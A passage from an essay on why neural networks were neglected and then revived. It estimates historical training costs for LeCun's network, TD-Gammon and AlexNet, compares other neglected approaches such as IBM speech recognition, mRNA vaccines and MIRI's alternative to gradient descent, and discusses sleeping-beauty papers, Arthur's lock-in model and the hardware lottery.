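
With the price of the machine spread over five years, those 23 days cost about 63,000 dollars. If someone could have bought a five-hundredth of the computer for 10,000 dollars, training on it would have taken 32 years. Training would have taken more than seven months on the fastest computer of 1964, which was about a tenth as fast as the 7600.

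So a laboratory could have trained the network in 1970. One run would have cost more than the $40,000 or $50,000 that ONR could offer a project in the 1960s, but much less than ARPA could offer. Research takes more than one run, and ten would have cost about $630,000 and occupied one of the world's best computers for most of a year.

### Silicon, memory and the missing learning rule

The same participant suggested using special hardware to avoid the price of general-purpose computers. Minos, the SRI machine, already stored its weights in magnetic cores, and the participant cited 1960s work on core circuits that could switch 10,000 times a second. If special hardware updated 10,000 weights at once at that rate, it would perform 10⁸ operations a second and train TD-Gammon in a little over two days.

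A computer engineer in the discussion objected that this would need too much silicon. Ordinary computers of the time were affordable because they used one small arithmetic unit over and over, whereas a machine that updates all its weights at once needs circuits for every weight. The Intel 4004, a complete processor from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Even if each of TD-Gammon's 8,000 weights needed only as much circuitry as a 4004, the machine would need 8,000 chips, or about 18 million transistors. Magnetic cores could replace some of the silicon, but the suggestion doesn't specify how they would do the multiplications that backpropagation requires.

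The engineer's other objection concerned memory. A payroll program reads each employee's record once every two weeks, whereas a neural network needs all its weights for every answer. TD-Gammon's weights and the running totals for its learning rule come to about 40,000 numbers, which would have fit in the 7600's fast memory, since it had room for 65,000. Photographs pose a much larger problem. The 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet contest take up about 236 gigabytes at the size AlexNet used. Storing them would have taken nearly 1,200 disk drives of 200 megabytes each, a large size for the 1970s.

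TD-Gammon also needed more than hardware. It used backpropagation and a rule for learning from successive estimates that Tesauro took from a 1988 paper. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had used a cruder version of that rule in the 1950s, so someone could conceivably have discovered it earlier, but a laboratory in 1970 would have had to make that discovery itself.

It is hard to guess how much such a program would have changed people's minds. Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG, developed in the 1970s, judged positions by hand-written rules and won a short match against the world champion in 1979. Tesauro rates BKG as a very strong intermediate or weak advanced player, so a network that received only the raw board would have been at best about as good. But it would have reached that level without an expert's help, which researchers might have found interesting. The engineer doubted that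 early networks would have had much practical use, since small conventional programs already controlled aircraft and factories well.

### When AlexNet became affordable

AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, needed far more computing than either of the earlier networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the size of every layer, and those sizes work out to about 720 million multiplications for a forward pass on one image. With the additions and the backward pass included, training on one image once takes about 4.3 billion operations. The team went through 1.2 million images roughly 90 times, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training took five to six days, so the two graphics cards together averaged about a trillion operations a second.

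To find out when this became affordable, one needs to know how fast earlier hardware was on similar work. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed layer-by-layer training of the kind Hinton's group had introduced in 2006. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card with the ordinary dual-core processor in the same computer. (ONR, which had once paid for Rosenblatt's work, was among the funders.)

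For layers in which every input connects to every hidden unit, the card was 13 to 73 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest networks. When each hidden unit was connected to only a patch of the image, the card was about 10 times faster. It was more than 100 times faster on convolution, the calculation that takes up most of AlexNet's training, but for that test Raina and colleagues compared it with less carefully optimised programs.

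The largest fully connected layer tested had 45 million weights. The card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, and the processor took 35 hours. Each example required about 450 million operations, so the card performed roughly 260 billion operations a second and the processor fewer than 4 billion. On a smaller layer, the processor reached 14 billion a second. The table uses these speeds for the three networks.

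| Network | Operations to train | Control Data 7600 (1969) | Dual-core processor (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit network | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | under 2 hours | under 20 seconds |
| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 23 days | 25 to 95 minutes |
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1,500 years | 1 to 4 years |

At the speed that Raina and colleagues measured, one GTX 280 would have trained AlexNet in about three weeks. The card had only 1 gigabyte of memory, compared with 3 gigabytes on each card used in 2012, so a team would have had to split the network across several cards. That would have been awkward, but the cards cost a few hundred dollars each, so a determined group could have trained a network like AlexNet in 2009 on an ordinary research budget.

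Researchers could not easily have succeeded earlier by buying many ordinary processors. Raina and colleagues explain that each correction to the weights depends on the previous one, which makes the work hard to divide among machines. They also cite a 2006 paper on training convolutional networks on graphics chips, so the idea of using these chips was available a few years earlier, though the hardware was slower.

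Large collections of labelled photographs became available at about the same time as the graphics chips used to train neural networks. AlexNet's builders write that labelled collections had until recently contained only tens of thousands of images. Li published ImageNet in 2009 and held its first contest in 2010. An undated abstract for Hinton's talk *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters* describes networks of about 100 million weights that trained in a few days on graphics chips. The abstract apparently predates the 2012 contest, and both of the image collections it mentions had far fewer than a million labelled examples. This suggests that labels were scarcer than computing power by then.

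Suitable graphics cards were available in 2009 and suitable photographs by 2010, so neglect can explain a delay of only two or three years in this case, unless more money could have produced the photographs sooner, which it might have. If Li's estimate of 18 years of undergraduate labelling was for all 14 million images, the same students could have labelled the contest's 1.2 million in about a year and a half. A well-funded group could have paid for that in 2004 if it could find enough photographs, but it would then have had to wait for the graphics cards.

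### Hinton's four mistakes

In his 2015 slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton writes that everyone drew the wrong conclusions about backpropagation in 1986. He says the real reasons it disappointed people were that the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong function in each unit.

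Three years earlier, in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he had said that computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. He was talking there about the 1990s, which explains some of the difference, but neither pair of numbers looks carefully calculated. The figures above allow a rough check. The 1989 Sun workstation did about 250,000 operations a second on LeCun's network, and AlexNet's cards were about 4 million times faster. AlexNet had about 165 times as many training images as the digit network. By this comparison, the 2015 slides are closer on computer speed and the 2012 lecture on data.

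More research money could have done little to produce faster computers, since no grant for neural networks came close to what Nvidia spent on its graphics cards. It could have paid for more labels, as the ImageNet calculation suggests, but probably not for millions of digital photographs in 1986.

The other two mistakes were easy to fix. Initial weights that are too small make the error signal fade even faster, since a weight of 0.1 passes on only a tenth of it. Choosing better random numbers avoids this without requiring a better machine. Fukushima had already used the simpler unit function in 1969. AlexNet's builders report that it made training several times faster, and that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. A few more people trying different settings in the late 1980s could plausibly have corrected both mistakes.

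When Karpathy changed only the activation function in the 1989 digit network, it made little difference, so a researcher who ran the same test in 1989 would have had no reason to keep the change. The change became important in much larger and deeper networks.

### Gains that small trials miss

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much compute each new method saves in language models, and whether the saving depends on the size of the model. If an old method uses compute *C* and a new one gets the same result with *C*/*f*, then *f* is the gain. This gain can grow with *C*, though researchers often treat it as fixed.

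Suppose that an old method halves its error each time compute increases 1,000-fold, that a new one halves it with every 100-fold increase, and that the two start out equal. (These numbers are invented.)

| Error, as a share of the starting error | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
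| 1/8 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who compared the two methods only at the smallest size would think the new one was worthless.

Gundlach and colleagues found a real case of this in the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, and estimate that at that scale the switch alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

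That last figure is uncertain. The largest model they trained had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which their fitted curves begin. They also warn that LSTMs might do better with careful tuning at every size. Any comparison between a popular method and a neglected one has this problem. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs. The paper mentions a similar case, in which a simple rule for adjusting weights looked clearly worse than a newer one until other researchers found better settings for the simple rule.

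Small trials are still useful for most ideas. Gundlach and colleagues also tested several refinements made to transformers after 2017, and these saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size they tried. All the tested improvements together, including the change of architecture, reduced the compute needed for small models by less than a factor of 10. An idea that does badly in a small trial is therefore more likely to be a poor idea than one whose benefits, like the transformer's, show mainly at larger scale.

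Supporters of a failing method can always say that it only needs to be bigger, and a researcher can test this by running it and a rival method at several sizes to see whether the gap narrows. The test needs only modest equipment, but even careful extrapolation can go wrong. In 2020 a group at OpenAI used small models to work out how to divide compute between larger networks and more data. Two years later a group at DeepMind showed that the recommendation gave too little weight to data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at the same 2023 budget.

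In the 1990s, neural networks tied with support vector machines on a few thousand digits, which was weak evidence of how the two would compare on photographs. LeCun was right to tell his hosts that he lacked data, but they could not check his prediction. A funder could reasonably have paid for a larger dataset to test it.

### Spending without hindsight

The calculations for 1969 and 2009 give the cost of one successful training run by someone who already knows what to do. Finding out what to do costs much more, but that cost is hard to estimate because failed attempts leave few records. With a faster computer, Widrow's group could have tested more ideas for training two layers, but they would still have had to think of the right one.

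The estimates also assume that everything else would have happened as it did. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the available hardware and software greatly influenced research on neural networks, which is the point behind Hooker's hardware lottery. Research can also influence hardware and software. If a network had read postcodes in 1972, more students might have joined the field, and companies might have started building chips for it long before video games created a market for graphics cards, in which case the dates above are too late. But an early success on digits might also have led to a decade of failure on photographs and another loss of interest.

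Extra money would also have gone to people already in the field, for the projects they wanted to do. In the late 1960s it would have gone mainly to Rosenblatt, since the other two large American groups had left the field. He would probably have spent it on finishing Tobermory, and we can't tell from estimates of computing costs whether a bigger budget would have helped him find a way to train the earlier layers.

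## Comparison cases: what became of other neglected or abandoned approaches

Even if more money would have brought neural networks forward by several years, a funder still needs to know how often neglected approaches revive, and one famous success cannot show that. The problem is selection bias, because the way people pick examples already favours one answer.

### An illustrative base rate

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from a short record. If *s* out of *n* past cases succeeded, the estimated chance that the next case succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added numbers prevent a short record from producing an estimate of 0 or 100 per cent. With neural networks as the only case, the estimate is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent, which is far too high to believe.

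A longer list might include nine cases. Neural networks, IBM's statistical speech recognition and messenger-RNA vaccines recovered. The other six did not: Cyc, expert systems, genetic algorithms, artificial life, the company Numenta's brain models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's search for an alternative to deep learning. The table shows the estimate for these nine cases, and then with forgotten failures added.

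| Forgotten failures added | Total cases | Revivals | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 4/11 = 36% |
| 10 | 19 | 3 | 4/21 = 19% |
| 100 | 109 | 3 | 4/111 = 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 3 | 4/1,011 = 0.4% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many failures belong in the first column. Laplace's rule also treats the cases as random draws from one pool, and a list compiled from memory is not a random sample.

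Even a mild bias in memory can greatly inflate the apparent success rate of neglected approaches. If 20 of 1,000 such approaches turn out to be highly valuable, the true rate is 2 per cent. But suppose people remember all 20 successes and only one in 25 of the failures, or about 39. Successes then make up 34 per cent of the cases they remember, close to the share in the list of nine.

### Speech recognition and messenger RNA

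In the 1970s, most researchers who worked on language believed that a computer needed knowledge of grammar and of the world. According to Communications of the ACM, they liked to compare the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana." Only a system that knew about fruit flies could tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second.

A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead trained a statistical model on large amounts of text. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The model, called a hidden Markov model, combines two probabilities: how well each candidate word fits the recorded sound, and how often that word follows the one before it. Suppose a recording fits "flower" and "flour" equally well and the previous word was "plain". If "plain flour" occurs 40 times in the training text and "plain flower" once, the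 program chooses "flour" without any information about baking.

Large collections of electronic text were rare at the time. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Computers then became much cheaper. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in language processing by about 1992, and by the end of the decade they ran on home computers. In the speech tests of 2012, deep neural networks beat an older method descended from IBM's.

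IBM's speech recognition method was unpopular with linguists, but it never lacked funding, because the company hoped that speech recognition would sell mainframes at a time when smaller computers were taking business from them. The case therefore supports the claim that experts can be wrong about an unfashionable method, but it is weak evidence that underfunded methods recover.

Messenger-RNA vaccines are a better example of an approach that lacked money. Messenger RNA carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the parts of the cell that make proteins. The vaccines deliver instructions for one protein of a virus, the body's cells make that protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In the 1990s injected messenger RNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly failed to win grants to work on it, and the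 university demoted her in 1995.

In 2005 Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of messenger RNA's four building blocks with a slightly altered version largely prevented the inflammation it caused. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles that could carry the molecule into cells. Investors and DARPA were funding the method by the early 2010s, so its worst funding shortage ended well before the pandemic. In late 2020 two messenger-RNA vaccines reduced cases of COVID-19 by about 95 per cent in large trials, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023. Political support has since weakened in the United States, where the health department cancelled 22 messenger-RNA projects worth nearly 500 million dollars in 2025.

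In AI, both revivals replaced systems that were easier to read. The weights in IBM's model did not stand for particular pieces of knowledge, so they did not show the reasons for its output. But at least one readable approach also went from marginal to mainstream. The leading AI methods of the 1960s and 1970s did not use probability. In the 1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California developed Bayesian networks, diagrams that link statements and attach probabilities to the links. In a network for repairing cars, for example, a node for "flat battery" might connect to "dim headlights" and "engine won't start". Dim headlights would raise the probability of a flat battery, and a mechanic could follow the link to see why.

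Pearl published his main book on Bayesian networks in 1988, and within a few years leading researchers from both the symbolic and neural-network camps had adopted probabilistic methods. He won the Turing Award in 2011. Adding Bayesian networks to the list as a fourth revival raises the estimate from 36 to 42 per cent. The list is so short that this one debatable choice matters a good deal.

### Cyc and expert systems

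Symbolic AI received plenty of public money in the 1980s, so its record shows what readable systems achieved when well funded. Cyc's staff wrote an average of about 740,000 rules a year from 1984 to 2017, yet in 2021 IEEE Spectrum judged Cyc nowhere near general intelligence. Lenat died in 2023. His company, Cycorp, has sold the technology to businesses and government agencies.

Cyc also shows that a readable system can become too large to read in full. At ten seconds per rule and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need 34 years to read its 24.5 million rules. A person can still check the handful of rules behind a single answer.

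Expert systems were also well funded, and the technique remained in use after their market collapsed. Besides its use in the business software mentioned earlier, rule-based automation became central to network security, according to Communications of the ACM. Expert systems did not lead to general intelligence, but they succeeded as ordinary software.

Both approaches needed more hours of specialists' work to add more knowledge, and those hours did not become cheaper. IBM's speech system, by contrast, improved with more text and faster machines, which became much cheaper every few years.

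### Genetic algorithms, artificial life and Numenta

Genetic algorithms are modeled on evolution. A program starts with a set of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by combining parts of the better ones. The scores usually rise over many rounds. The method was fashionable in the 1990s.

Artificial life was a broader attempt to study living systems by building imitations of them. Christopher Langton started it, and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, promoted it. In the best-known experiment, the ecologist Tom Ray filled a virtual computer with small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray reported that they evolved in patterns like those of natural populations.

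In 1996 a textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life, in which he included genetic algorithms, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and connectionism. A funder then could reasonably have thought it the most promising, since the other two were disappointing people. Artificial life later faded as a unified field, although biologists still simulate living processes under the name of systems biology. Genetic algorithms became one of many tools for design and scheduling problems. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combined the idea behind them with language models, which propose changes to a program while an evolutionary procedure keeps the versions that score best. If that line of work grows, genetic algorithms may need to be counted as revived, though in combination with neural networks.

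Numenta began in 2005 with private money, much of it from its founder Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from the Palm handheld computer. Hawkins thought that AI should copy the cortex, the brain's outer layer, much more closely than ordinary neural networks do. Numenta's models learned sequences while keeping only a small share of their units active at any time, and the company used them to spot unusual readings in streams of data. They never came close to matching deep learning on images or language. In the 2020s Numenta applied some of its ideas to making ordinary neural networks run faster, and a separate non-profit project now continues the work on the cortex. Hawkins's patience and money kept the approach alive for twenty years without producing a breakthrough, so patient funding is not enough to guarantee one.

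### A search for an alternative to deep learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the project that most resembles a bet on readable AI. MIRI studies alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Its leaders believed systems built like today's would be too opaque to align. MIRI (2017) announced it would explore new research directions alongside its existing mathematical work and aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years.

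In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by small corrections to the weights. MIRI wanted the alternative to be transparent and easier to align from the start. It could be slower or more expensive, but it had to apply to a similarly wide range of tasks. Soares also did not want to return to symbolic AI. The researchers tested their ideas by building software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

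Soares warned that these algorithms would not sort pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI judged its progress mainly by whether researchers had become less confused about basic concepts such as optimisation, and he acknowledged that practical demonstrations gave only weak evidence of this. He also wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon.

The table shows MIRI's spending alongside its own assessments. The figures come from three MIRI documents: *2018 in review* (2019), a fundraising appeal (2019), and *2020 updates and strategy* (2020).

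| Year | Spending by the whole organisation | MIRI's assessment of the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Work begins |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Steady and significant, but much slower than it would like |
| 2019 | about $6 million | Slower than expected, with better results likely before long |
| 2020 | over $7.4 million | "Largely failed" |

Soares used "largely failed" to mean that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep working mainly on the project. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI stopped partly because it expected very capable AI to arrive before work at this pace could produce anything useful. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research. The organisation changed direction again in 2023, and MIRI (2024) says policy and communications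 will probably take priority over research from then on.

It is unclear whether MIRI's project was simply too small. MIRI spent about 17 million dollars from 2018 to 2020, more than CIFAR gave its neural-network programme in ten years. But MIRI's total includes recruitment workshops, new offices and other research, and the project's share is not public. By early 2020 the whole research team had 20 people. CIFAR's researchers also drew salaries from universities and built on decades of published work. MIRI was trying to create a new foundation in about three years, while neural networks took 26 years to get from the backpropagation paper to AlexNet.

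How much a failure shows depends on how likely the team was to succeed if a solution existed. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a workable alternative to gradient descent exists. If a team of this size had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it in three years, the failure lowers the 20 per cent to

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent.

If the team had a 50 per cent chance of finding such a method, the probability that one exists falls to 11 per cent. (These starting numbers are invented.) With a goal this ambitious, the lower chance of success seems more realistic, so the failure should not change anyone's mind much about whether such a method exists. It is better evidence about the time and money needed, since a few years and a few million dollars a year were not enough, even for people who cared a great deal about the answer.

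Secrecy makes the failure harder to learn from. MIRI kept most of the research private, partly because its insights might have helped other people build dangerous systems, and partly because researchers said they could think more freely in private. Soares expected that MIRI would lose useful outside criticism and that donors would find the work harder to judge. Outsiders also can't determine which of his three explanations is right, or pick up the project where it stopped. By contrast, Karpathy could rebuild the 1989 digit network because LeCun's team had published most of the design.

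In the discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a MIRI employee later wrote in a personal capacity that a large, speculative research push of this kind had been "absolutely the right bet" although it produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so the comment may refer to the end of this project or to a later one. A bet can be sensible and still fail, but an organisation has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion about its own past bets.

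The failure of MIRI's project is some evidence that a transparent replacement for gradient descent is hard to find. It has almost no bearing on whether readable models can do well on narrower tasks, because the project did not test decision trees, additive models or neurosymbolic systems.

### How often neglected papers recover

No one has a complete list of neglected approaches, but citation databases list nearly all neglected papers. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations.

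Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better Late Than Never*, followed about 450,000 papers from 1980 until 2000. They found 60 that had at most one citation in their first three years but later became highly cited, meaning at least 50 citations and ten times the average for their journal. With a limit of two citations in the first five years, they found 16.

*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) expresses the 60 papers as a rate of 1.3 per 10,000. It describes the test as covering five years, but the original count used three. Glänzel and Garfield wrote the paper to defend the use of citations in judging scientists, and Garfield had founded the institute that sold the citation index, so they had an interest in a low rate.

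For a funder of neglected work, the relevant odds are those for neglected papers, which are even lower. About 40 per cent of the papers, or 180,000, had no citations in their first three years. Even if those were the only neglected papers, 60 recoveries would be one in 3,000. Neglected papers also did badly on the looser test of receiving more than 15 citations by 2000. A quarter of all the papers met it, compared with 0.3 per cent of those with no citations in their first five years.

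Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They studied 22 million papers and found delayed recognition to be "not exceptional". Instead of choosing a cut-off, they gave every paper a score. They drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and then measured how far the actual citations fell below that line. If *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line, the score is

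*B* = sum of (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) ÷ max(1, *c*ₜ), for every year up to the best one.

A paper whose citations rise steadily to 20 a year scores 0. If a paper instead has no citations for ten years and then jumps to 20 in year ten, the straight line from its first year to its peak rises by 2 a year, and the yearly gaps between that line and its actual citations add up to 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the jump comes in year twenty, the score is 190.

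Ke and colleagues found a smooth range of scores with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Most papers had low scores. Among physics papers with scores above about 22, the curve they fitted implies that scores ten times as high are about 22 times as rare. Short delays are common and extreme ones are rare, so the two studies are compatible. Ke and colleagues included only papers with at least one citation, so the most forgotten work is missing from their data.

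Their extreme cases include a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that went largely unnoticed for about a century. Many of the highest-scoring papers later became important in a discipline other than the one they were written for. Glänzel and Garfield give a more typical example, a 1980 paper that explained why the semiconductor gallium nitride gives off yellow light. It had only two citations until 1992. Interest in the material then grew, and the paper began to receive 20 to 30 citations a year.

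*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a paper's chance of being rediscovered falls rapidly with each further year in which it gets almost no citations. The length of the wait matters less for papers that continue to get a few citations. This was the position of neural networks in the 1990s, when they were already being used to read cheques and researchers regularly published work on them.

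These rates don't apply directly to whole approaches, because an approach consists of thousands of papers and one good result can revive it. Citations also measure attention rather than merit. *A mathematical theory of citing* produced a sleeping beauty in a simulation of scientists who choose much of what they cite at random, so a late burst of citations does not prove that a paper had hidden value. Some papers that never received such a burst may also have deserved one.

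### What the revivals had in common

In all three revivals, people could identify specific obstacles, which were later removed. Neural networks needed more computing power and labelled data, IBM's speech system needed text and cheaper machines, and messenger RNA caused inflammation. MIRI, by contrast, could not say whether its obstacle was the theory, the execution or the subject itself.

Before they became popular, the revived approaches also had results that a sceptic could check. Neural networks read cheques in the 1990s, IBM's program transcribed sentences in 1984, and Karikó and Weissman showed in 2005 that altered RNA caused less inflammation. MIRI had no comparable demonstration. But expert systems and genetic algorithms had checkable results too, so such results do not guarantee a revival.

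The contrast between cheap and expensive inputs fits Cyc and expert systems well, because they depended on specialists' time. It doesn't explain why genetic algorithms, which also benefit from faster computers, fell behind.

Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish any of these patterns. There are 84 ways to choose three cases out of nine, so a feature that belongs to three of them by chance has a 1 in 84 chance of matching the three revivals exactly. Someone who tried 60 such unrelated features would have about an even chance of finding a perfect match. The features above are better supported than random ones because there are reasons to expect them to matter, but the person who chose them already knew which approaches had succeeded.

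## Theories of how a field settles on one approach too early

A good approach that nobody revives produces no success to record, so no list of cases can show how many good approaches have been lost. Economists and philosophers have instead built models of how a field could lose a good approach even when everyone in it behaves sensibly.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur analysed two new technologies that compete to replace an old one in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment. Their tastes differ, but both technologies also have what economists call increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable with every person who adopts it, for instance because engineers learn from its use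 and improve it.

Suppose that researchers are choosing between two methods, and that half of them are theorists and half are engineers. Each earlier user of a method adds 1 point to its value, since there is more software to borrow and there are more colleagues to ask. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Value of method A | Value of method B |
|---|---|---|
| To a theorist | 12 + earlier users of A | 6 + earlier users of B |
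| To an engineer | 8 + earlier users of A | 10 + earlier users of B |

Averaged over both groups, A starts at 10 points and B at 8, so the field would be better off with A. At first, theorists choose A and engineers choose B. Engineers prefer B by only 2 points, so they switch to A once it is 3 users ahead. Theorists prefer A by 6 points, so they switch to B once it is 7 users ahead. After either switch, everyone picks the leading approach, and its lead keeps growing.

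Suppose four engineers arrive, then one theorist, then four more engineers. B now has 8 users and A has 1. The next theorist would get 12 + 1 = 13 points from A and 6 + 8 = 14 from B, so they choose B, and so does everyone after them. The field has settled on the worse method even though everyone chose sensibly.

A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability at each arrival, until it reaches either 3 or −7. The chance that it reaches 3 first is 7/(3 + 7), or 70 per cent, so B, the worse method, wins 30 per cent of the time. The contest lasts 3 × 7 = 21 arrivals on average.

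When B is 7 users ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would persuade the next theorist to choose A. After 100 more people have chosen B, it would take more than 101 points. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, concludes that the timing of government subsidies matters a great deal. Small subsidies to the losing side do nothing once the leader is far enough ahead, and a large one may drive out the leader instead of keeping both in use.

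The result depends on increasing returns. Some technologies get worse as more people adopt them, as hydroelectric power does when builders run out of good dam sites. People then move to the less crowded option, and both survive. Applying the model to a scientific field therefore requires knowing whether each additional researcher makes a method more or less attractive.

Arthur's main historical example is the car. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, manufacturers switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that steam might have been better with the same development, though he advises caution about such claims. Over six years, four leading journals rejected Arthur's paper on the theory, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing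 Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits the paper with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

### Chips and programming languages

Equipment is an important source of increasing returns in AI. *The Hardware Lottery* explains why ordinary processors suited neural networks so badly. These processors carry out instructions one at a time, and all their data passes through a single channel from memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, each with its own weight, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A graphics chip does many of these multiplications at once.

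Hooker's most striking evidence is a pair of experiments. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. (The team's own paper describes three machines, so this count may cover only one of them, but the saving was enormous either way.)

Symbolic AI had much better tools. Its programming languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logical statements well, and most of the unusual computers that companies and governments built in the 1980s suited those languages. Researchers who wanted to train neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab appeared in 1992, and most wrote everything in lower-level languages such as C++.

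Hooker treats this match between symbolic AI and its machines as one reason symbolic AI was popular. The influence probably ran both ways, since manufacturers built computers for LISP because their customers worked on symbolic AI. This is the same loop as in Arthur's model, with money leading to machines, machines to results, and results to more money.

Building a special chip for neural networks was also risky. The number of transistors on an ordinary chip doubled about every two years, and a new design took two to three years to develop. If speed grew at the same rate, a special chip that took three years had to be 2.8 times as fast as the ordinary processors available when work began just to match those available when it went on sale. The video game market solved this problem by accident.

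The hardware lottery explains the late success on photographs better than it explains the neglect of small networks. By the estimate given earlier, a 1969 computer could have trained LeCun's digit network in under two hours, so unsuitable processors cannot have been the only reason nobody tried.

### Whether specialised chips raise the cost of departing today

Ordinary processors now improve more slowly, so companies design chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker argued in 2020 that this specialisation makes it more costly to work on anything else, and gave capsule networks as an example. These image-recognition networks use small groups of units to represent the parts of an object. Each group sends its output mainly to groups in the next layer whose predictions agree with its own. The design was meant to fix known faults in convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated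 objects. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and on Google's AI chips, which are built around multiplying large tables of numbers.

Capsule networks have stayed marginal since then, which could be because the chips held back a good idea or because the idea was not very good. Hooker leaves open whether they have a future, and her example shows only that they were harder to test than they should have been.

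Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, repeats the warning from inside Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes some of these chips. Google's first such chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as other chips of its time. A rival method that cannot use such a chip starts at a disadvantage of roughly that size. New methods can appear within weeks, but a chip takes two to three years to design, so its designers have to bet on methods that are already popular. Yazdanbakhsh suggests chips that combine fixed circuits for common operations with a more flexible part for new ones, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. The article presents arguments and history but does not measure how much research the chips have prevented.

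Its example of a method at risk is text diffusion, which starts from noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one piece at a time. This example became less convincing in May 2025, a month after the article, when Google DeepMind itself demonstrated an experimental text diffusion model that wrote faster than its ordinary ones. Text diffusion models usually contain a transformer, so existing chips run them well.

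State space models are another alternative that researchers have adapted to these chips. In 2024 the designers of Mamba, the best-known of these models, reformulated it so that most of its work became matrix multiplication. Papers on state space models have multiplied since 2023 but remain few. Researchers can evidently still depart from the transformer when they can rewrite the alternative as arithmetic the chips do well.

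A large collection of if-then rules is harder to adapt to graphics chips, because each input takes a different path through the rules and the chips are fastest when they do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This hardly matters for small tables of data, which a laptop can handle, but it would matter for a rule-based system as large as a modern language model.

Departing from the leading method has therefore become more expensive only in relative terms. A researcher can test an unusual idea on ordinary processors more cheaply today than in 1990, but the leading method has become cheaper much faster, so the rival looks worse by comparison. This matters most to a company choosing a product and to a researcher whose reviewers expect results at the scale of the leading method. People who agree with the AI researcher Richard Sutton that methods which exploit more computing win in the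 end, a view he calls the "bitter lesson", will be less troubled by this disadvantage.

### Dividing researchers between theories

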